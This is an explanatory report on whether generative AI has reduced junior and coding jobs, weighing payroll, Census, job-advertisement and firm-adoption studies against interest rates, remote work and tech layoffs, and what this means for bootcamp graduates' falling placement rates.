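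Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they allowed for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their payroll data, the gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They think the results differ mainly because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler also defined juniors by the seniority of the job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age, so a 31-year-old in her first programming job would count as a junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

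The Stanford team also found a gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is not the whole explanation. For programmers, the effects of AI and remote work are much harder to separate, because their work is both highly exposed to AI and easy to do remotely. Remote work may also have made it easier for firms to adopt generative AI, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to do so.

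### A break in late 2022 or a decline from 2024

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau study using official records that link workers to employers, provides the strongest evidence for a change at the time of ChatGPT's release. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after the release and stayed low. Their employment declined by 12% over ten quarters, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable.

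Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation and found that highly exposed industries are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, about 3 of the 12 points, but they do not explain why hiring fell so suddenly.

Some of Tucker's tests show that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, so the later break is not perfectly clean. Large technology layoffs were also under way in late 2022, although the pattern extends to most sectors. The study measures exposure by industry rather than occupation, so it counts a receptionist at a software company as exposed and may miss a programmer at a hospital.

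The Stanford team dates the decline later, using a within-firm test that removes changes affecting all of a firm's young workers equally. In the February note, the relative decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the team accepts that other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start largely answers the Google economists' objection, since firms had had more than a year to adopt AI by then. It also matches the acceleration in Sweden. However, the 2024 date depends on the within-firm estimates, which became less certain in the August revision.

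Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that temporary causes are unlikely because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a single lasting drop in hiring can keep reducing young people's employment for years. Suppose firms hire 100 people a year at age 22 and so employ 400 people aged 22 to 25. If hiring drops to 80 a year and stays there, the group shrinks by 20 people a year for four years, until it reaches 320. A drop in late 2022 would therefore still have been reducing young people's employment in June 2026.

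The same arithmetic explains the odd finding in Tucker's study that the *rate* of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025. In the example, 80 hires for 320 workers is the same rate as 100 for 400, even though there are a fifth fewer openings. Something must still have kept hiring low for years, and interest rates had begun to fall by the end of the period. The continued weakness is evidence against a purely temporary cause, but the widening gap does not show that conditions got worse each year.

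### What the dates mean for bootcamp graduates

Bootcamp placements fell later than job advertisements. Nashville Software School's placement rate was still 91.3% in October 2022, six months after advertisements for exposed jobs had peaked nationally. Advertisements had fallen from a record level, so there were presumably still enough openings for most graduates. The placement rate had dropped to 68% by October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

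Codesmith's six-month rate fell around the same time, from about 80% for people who graduated in early 2022 to roughly 60% for those who graduated in the second half of the year. The later group was looking for work between July 2022 and June 2023, both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the placement dates alone cannot rule out an effect of AI.

Even so, AI was probably not the main cause of that first drop. Demand had been falling since the spring, few large firms were planning to use AI even at the end of 2023, and the Stanford team's within-firm test finds no significant effect before 2024. Tucker's study is the main evidence against this view.

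AI could have contributed more to Nashville's drop the following year, from 68% to 48%. But the earlier slump was still hurting graduates, since local job advertisements kept falling until December 2023 and the school had a backlog of job seekers.

The school's 2025 results are harder to explain by the events of 2022. Only 36.4% of its 2025 web development graduates found work in the field, even though interest rates had fallen from their peak and local employers were advertising more software jobs. This makes a lasting change in what firms want from beginners more plausible, and AI is one possible reason.

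Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas suggests why bootcamp graduates may have been especially vulnerable. Atkinson and Yamco found that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work mattered less. Students who leave a job to study full-time are outside the workforce until they start looking for work, so those who are hired quickly make this same move.

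The timing of the decline cannot show why employers became less willing to hire beginners, because interest rates, layoffs, tax bills and AI all changed within about two years. A better test is to compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that had not yet. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that companies adopting GitHub Copilot hired far fewer junior engineers but about as many experienced ones as before.

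## Programmer jobs across the economy and in firms that adopted AI

AI coding tools can now do much of the routine programming that bootcamps prepare people for, but this does not prove the tools have taken beginners' jobs. The number of Americans who write code for a living has kept growing since ChatGPT came out, though far more slowly than before. The most direct evidence of harm to beginners comes from American firms that hired people to build generative AI into their work. By mid-2024, junior employment at those firms had fallen about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising.

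### Why automating tasks need not remove jobs

Economists often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Egan (2026), in *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, writes that when AI does some of those tasks, the remaining workers may get more done, firms may need fewer people, new kinds of work may appear, and jobs may move to other industries. A junior web developer, for example, might build pages from a designer's drawings, fix small bugs and clarify clients' vague requests. AI can build the pages and fix many of the bugs, but the firm may still need as many developers if it sells more websites.

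Suppose AI halves the programming time a website takes, and competition halves the price. Agencies would then need 25% fewer hours of programming if customers ordered 50% more websites, but 50% more hours if customers ordered three times as many. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, says in an interview about this effect that economists know little about which kinds of work would see demand grow that much (Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*).

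In a well-known case of automation, cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, yet the number of American tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Crane and Soto estimate that the number would have grown greatly if tellers had kept their share of banking jobs.

Beginners could be worse off even if demand for software grows. If AI takes over the easy parts of programming and the remaining work needs more expertise, someone with twelve weeks of training is more likely to lack that expertise than someone with a computing degree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets*, the people who lose jobs to a new technology are not necessarily the ones who get the jobs it creates, which may be in other industries or places.

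In King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, Klein Teeselink recommends training workers in judgment, creativity and dealing with people if AI can do their most expert tasks. These skills would be hard to teach in a bootcamp lasting a few months, though many career changers already have some of them.

### What coding agents can do

A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program from a written instruction, runs it and corrects its own errors. In May 2026 Klein Teeselink said he no longer wrote code himself. He tells Claude Code or Codex, the agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, what he wants and checks the result. Agents have become more capable since then.

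That covers much of a typical first software job, such as turning a design into a web page, connecting it to a database, writing tests and fixing a bug that someone else has described. Someone still has to decide what to build and judge whether the result is correct and safe. Klein Teeselink expects much more of this checking, because people who can't program now produce software too, and he thinks the amount of new code could grow a hundredfold.

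However, checking code is a poor substitute for the old entry-level job, because it takes experience to spot a security hole in a program that appears to work. AI agents can also test and review code, so people may not be doing even this work for long.

Programmers were early and heavy users of AI. Crane and Soto cite data from February 2025 in which tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up more than a third of requests to Claude, excluding business accounts. These occupations employ only 3.4% of American workers.

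### Programmers and developers in the official figures

US statistics distinguish computer programmers, who in principle write code to a specification, from software developers, who also design the software. If AI is replacing routine programming, programmers should lose jobs before developers do. Programmers made up 0.29% of American workers in 2022 and developers 1.37%, according to Crane and Soto. That is very roughly 450,000 programmers and 2.2 million developers.

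Crane and Soto concluded that developers and programmers do much the same work, which makes the distinction between them less useful than it looks. They used a statistical model to score occupations from the Department of Labor's lists of job tasks. The list for developers hardly mentions coding, and the model rated programming as less important for them than for business intelligence analysts. But many of the people whom the Census Bureau classified as developers in 2018 had described their own duties as writing code, so Crane and Soto overrode the model's score.

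A firm can also change a programmer's title to "developer" without changing the job. A fall in the number of programmers alongside growth in the number of developers would therefore be weak evidence that AI had replaced routine coding but not software design. The same problem affects the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for developers and web developers, which moved in opposite directions after 2022.

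### The slowdown in coding jobs

Crane and Soto avoid much of this difficulty by combining the occupations. The Department of Labor rates the importance of programming in most occupations from 1 to 5, and the two economists count people as coders if their occupation scores above about 2.76. The ten occupations that qualify had about 5.7 million jobs in 2022, or 3.7% of employment. Developers account for 37% of these jobs. Another third are in a category that combines computer scientists and web developers, and the rest include database administrators and physicists.

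These figures count beginners together with people who have been programming for thirty years, so they are only a rough guide to how bootcamp graduates fared.

The number of coders grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ them. To remove it, Crane and Soto calculate how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries:

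expected growth = sum over industries of (share of coders working in the industry × growth of the industry's other jobs)

Suppose 60% of coders work for software firms, where other jobs shrink by 5%, and 40% work for banks, where other jobs grow by 5%. Coding jobs should then shrink by 1%. If they shrink by 4%, the other three percentage points are specific to coders.

| Industries | Coders' annual growth before ChatGPT | Slowdown afterwards | Slowdown after removing industry conditions |
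|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| At least 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Fewer than 10% are coders | 3.9% | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |

In the industries with the most coders, the adjustment removes about two-fifths of the slowdown, so the slump in technology companies clearly mattered. In other industries, it makes the slowdown larger. This is some of the better evidence that the problem was specific to coding jobs. As a check, Crane and Soto ran the same test on the jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent change.

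The method assumes that a shock to an industry affects all its occupations in proportion, which may not have been true of the pandemic boom. A software company that had hired too many programmers would later cut programmers and keep its accountants. The calculation would then count the end of over-hiring as a change specific to coders, even if AI had nothing to do with it. The tax rule on software development raises the same problem because it made programmers in particular more expensive. Crane and Soto find it reassuring that the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the rule probably mattered less.

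The result depends somewhat on which occupations are included. When the two economists made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out software developers made little difference.

### When the gap opened

Coding jobs had already been falling behind other jobs in their industries by about 1% a year before ChatGPT. The 3.2 points measure how much faster they fell behind afterwards. The gap did not widen significantly until mid-2024, close to the date the Stanford team found when it compared jobs within the same firms.

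A formal statistical test instead finds a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. GitHub Copilot was already available, but Crane and Soto doubt that it explains the break. They think the test is probably merging the end of the pandemic boom and a later effect of AI into a single break. The monthly survey data are noisy enough that either reading is possible.

### What a shortfall of 500,000 jobs means

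Crane and Soto estimate that the United States would have had about 500,000 more coding jobs without the slowdown. The calculation takes 5.735 million jobs in November 2022 and removes 3% a year for three years:

5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000

The estimate measures slower growth in the number of coders, not how many people lost their jobs. At growth of 1% a year, the number of coders would have risen to about 5.9 million by late 2025, and the estimate implies that it would otherwise have reached about 6.4 million. Most of the people who would have been coders presumably found other work, and some may use their programming skills in jobs that the survey classifies differently. Crane and Soto also don't treat the estimate as a simple measure of AI's effect. Firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to replace programmers later, without any gain in productivity so far.

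Crane and Soto note that a crude calculation from an earlier version of the Stanford study gives a similar number, about 475,000. The match means little, because the Stanford figure covers young people in many occupations, while theirs covers coders of every age.

Slower growth can greatly reduce openings for newcomers even when nobody is dismissed, because employers hire new coders both to expand and to replace people who leave. If we assume that 4% of coders leave the occupation each year, newcomers can fill openings equal to 8.9% of the workforce when employment grows by 4.9%, but only 5% when it grows by 1%, a drop of 44%. The slowdown has several possible causes, but this example shows how total employment could keep rising while bootcamp placement rates fell by half.

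### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

National figures cannot show whether the employers that cut back on coders were the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use American résumés and job advertisements to study this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, by Vickers, gives the main figures from Klein Teeselink's research on British firms. The Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to employment records. Liu and Webber's Federal Reserve note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), looks at how many jobs American firms advertised.

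| Study | How it measures AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, US | Firm advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work | Junior employment down about 9%; no break in the senior trend |
| Klein Teeselink, UK | Share of the firm's work that AI could speed up | Junior employment down 5.8%; total down 4.5% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Workers' survey answers | No effect on earnings or hours |
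| Liu and Webber, US | AI use in the industry, or AI skills in the firm's earlier advertisements | No fall in total job advertisements |

None of these studies identifies bootcamp graduates, and all of them cover many occupations besides programming.

### The American study of junior and senior staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles and nearly 200 million job advertisements from about 281,000 firms. They searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out those for jobs that involved implementing generative AI in the firm. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms and had about 16% of the jobs.

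The test misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT but that did no such recruiting. But it seems to pick up real differences in how people work. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI in employees' own job descriptions rose much faster at adopters than at other firms.

Junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then began to fall at adopters in early 2023. The gap reached about 9% after six quarters. The fall was concentrated in occupations highly exposed to AI. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The study of GitHub Copilot found a similar split between junior and experienced engineers.

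Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model of how firms divide work to explain why less experienced workers would lose out from AI, even though trials usually find that it helps them most. For example, a software team might have ten tasks that each take 100 hours a month, with juniors doing the six simplest and seniors the four hardest. If AI takes over three of the juniors' tasks, they have 300 hours of work left, and if it also makes them 25% faster, that falls to 240. If AI also lets juniors take over one of the seniors' tasks and do it in 100 hours, their total rises to 340 hours, which is still 43% less than the original 600.

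The example assumes that the team goes on producing the same amount and needs a fixed mix of tasks. In the full model, the change in junior labour on each task that juniors keep is:

labour after ÷ labour before = (unit cost after ÷ unit cost before)^σ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the gain in speed and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute the output of one task for that of another. With σ at zero and δ at 25%, labour falls to 80% of its old level, as in the example. When σ is above 1, the firm may give juniors much more of the same work once they are faster, and demand for them can rise.

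Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to list the tasks in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. Tasks that AI can do became rarer in AI adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, relative to other firms' advertisements. The decline was 15 to 17 percentage points larger for the tasks most exposed to AI than for the least exposed, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Advertisements for senior jobs showed no similar change, and juniors did not seem to be taking over seniors' tasks.

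### How large the fall in junior hiring was

The decline came from hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison with other firms would predict. They hired about 30 people per quarter over the whole period, roughly half of them juniors, so the fall was closer to a quarter of their junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe it as about 80% because they compare it with the average of 5.06 juniors per quarter that firms in the study had previously hired, which is far below the adopters' own average.

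The smaller figure also fits the employment data better. A typical adopter had about 226 juniors. Four fewer hires and one fewer departure per quarter would reduce that number by about 8% in six quarters, close to the 9% the study found. An 80% cut in hiring would have reduced it much more.

Even if AI caused the entire 9% decline, the firms that adopted it employed too few juniors for this to explain a general collapse in junior hiring. They employed about an eighth of the juniors in the sample, by a rough calculation, so the decline equals about 1% of all junior jobs. The share is presumably higher in software, where adopters are more common, and other firms may have used AI without advertising for specialists.

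The comparison could also overstate the number of jobs lost. If an adopter turns away a graduate and a non-adopter hires her, the gap between the firms grows even though she has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but notes that studies of AI do not yet track where affected workers went. If these reports are right, bootcamp graduates hoping for those jobs would face more competition.

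Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that the decline among juniors was largest for those from mid-ranking universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones. Employers therefore did not simply turn away the applicants with the weakest credentials, at least among people with degrees.

### Whether AI explains the difference between firms

Adopters were unlike other firms long before they adopted anything.

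| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in jobs highly exposed to AI | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |

Large technology and consulting firms could have cut junior hiring in 2023 for many reasons other than AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger addressed part of this problem by comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm and allowing for different trends in each industry. With these adjustments, the decline was still about 9%. They also found no sign that AI adopters had cut junior staff more than other firms after earlier interest rate surprises.

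These checks do not rule out that a change of strategy at some firms explains the fall in junior jobs. A company that decided in 2023 to employ fewer, more experienced people might also have hired an AI specialist as part of the same plan. Its junior employment would then have fallen after it adopted AI, but AI might not be the main reason.

The timing is also a difficulty, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for an AI specialist. The number of firms doing so for the first time peaked at 456 in August 2023 and then stayed around 400 a month until the end of 2024. The main comparison counts all these firms as adopters from the start. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that many firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, and it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They add that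 the fall could be temporary if those firms overestimated AI.

A second test measures time from each firm's first advertisement. Junior employment shows no significant change beforehand, begins to fall about two quarters afterward, and is down 8% after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption itself mattered, although the advertisement date only roughly indicates when a firm began using AI.

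*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that economists still dispute such results, because a general hiring slowdown can shrink the junior workforce without targeting it. That objection is weaker against Hosseini and Lichtinger's study than against studies that compare age groups, because a general freeze at adopters should also have slowed the growth of senior employment, and they found no such slowdown. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more sceptical of the field as a whole and considers claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

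### The British and Danish results

Klein Teeselink's study covers millions of British job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. It scores each occupation by the estimated share of its tasks that AI could do in half the time, then averages these scores across a firm's employees. After ChatGPT's release, employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior positions. These firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new jobs. Advertisements for technical jobs such as software engineer and data analyst fell most, while those for customer-facing jobs such as sales representative rose slightly.

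This study measures exposure to AI, so a software company gets a high score even if nobody there uses it. Anything else that hurt British software companies after late 2022 could produce a similar result. Exposed and less exposed firms had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which makes older differences between them a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out the slump in technology hiring, which was also new. The effect appeared only in high-wage industries, where most programmers probably work.

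Klein Teeselink told Singh that his own study does not establish whether AI has replaced anyone. Employers may be hiring less, he said, because they do not know whether they will need people in a few years. Egan found a similar pattern across British occupations. New online job advertisements fell almost 40% from mid-2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. He warns that exposed occupations may simply be more sensitive to economic slowdowns.

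The main evidence on the other side is a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, it found that workers had adopted AI quickly, with no effect on their earnings or hours. The study asked people whether they used AI, which is more direct than guessing from their occupation. But employed people's pay and hours can stay the same while firms hire fewer beginners, and a survey of AI use at work misses aspiring programmers who never get a job. The Danish result is therefore stronger evidence against harm to existing workers than against a fall in junior hiring.

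### Total job advertisements did not fall

Liu and Webber used Lightcast data on job advertisements from September 2023 to November 2025. In one test, they compared industries by the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI. In another, they followed more than a million firms and measured AI adoption by how many of each firm's earlier advertisements asked for skills in AI or machine learning. They checked for changes in job advertisements one, three, six and twelve months later.

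Liu and Webber found no sign that greater AI use led to fewer job advertisements. Most estimates were slightly positive, but too small to matter. Even if AI had caused the whole difference between firms, it would have raised the number of advertisements in 2025 by no more than about 0.13%. They do not think AI caused the whole difference, since firms that invest in AI may simply be growing faster.

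This is good evidence against a general collapse in hiring, but much weaker evidence about beginners, because the note counts all of a firm's advertisements together. A company that replaced ten advertisements for junior programmers with ten for salespeople or senior engineers would show no change. Liu and Webber acknowledge that some occupations may have lost openings while firms advertised more jobs in others.

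Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that adopters advertised fewer jobs overall from early 2023. The starting dates may explain much of the disagreement. The data in Liu and Webber's Federal Reserve note begin in September 2023, so they would show no fall at a firm that cut its job ads that spring and then kept them steady. The two studies also define adoption differently. Liu and Webber count a company that hires machine-learning researchers to build new products as a user of AI, but Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to exclude companies that produce AI.

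### What employers say they have done

Some employers have said that AI changed their hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause some hiring because it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. They also quote an executive at the recruitment firm Hirewell, who said in 2025 that marketing agencies had "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff". Neither statement shows how many junior programming jobs disappeared, because IBM was describing a plan only months after ChatGPT came out and the recruiter was talking about marketing.

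Employers have also predicted more job cuts from AI than they have reported making. In an April 2024 survey cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, 78% of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In September 2025 the New York Fed reported that very few firms in its region had laid anyone off because of AI over the previous year, although more expected to do so or to hire less. Egan cites a British survey in which only 4% of the firms using AI had reduced their workforce because of it.

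Some firms are creating jobs around AI. Egan reports that demand for forward-deployed engineers, who adapt AI tools to a customer's business, has grown significantly since the start of 2023. More than 130,000 of the advertisements in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data were for jobs putting generative AI to use. Such jobs could suit career changers who know the customer's industry, but senior staff are likely to have an advantage where the work requires judging how a whole business runs.

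Questions about layoffs also don't count jobs that are never advertised, which is the kind of displacement that bootcamp graduates mostly face. Klein Teeselink, for example, says he may no longer need a research assistant to write code because an AI agent now does it. If he never advertises the post, beginners have one less job to apply for, even though no one was laid off.
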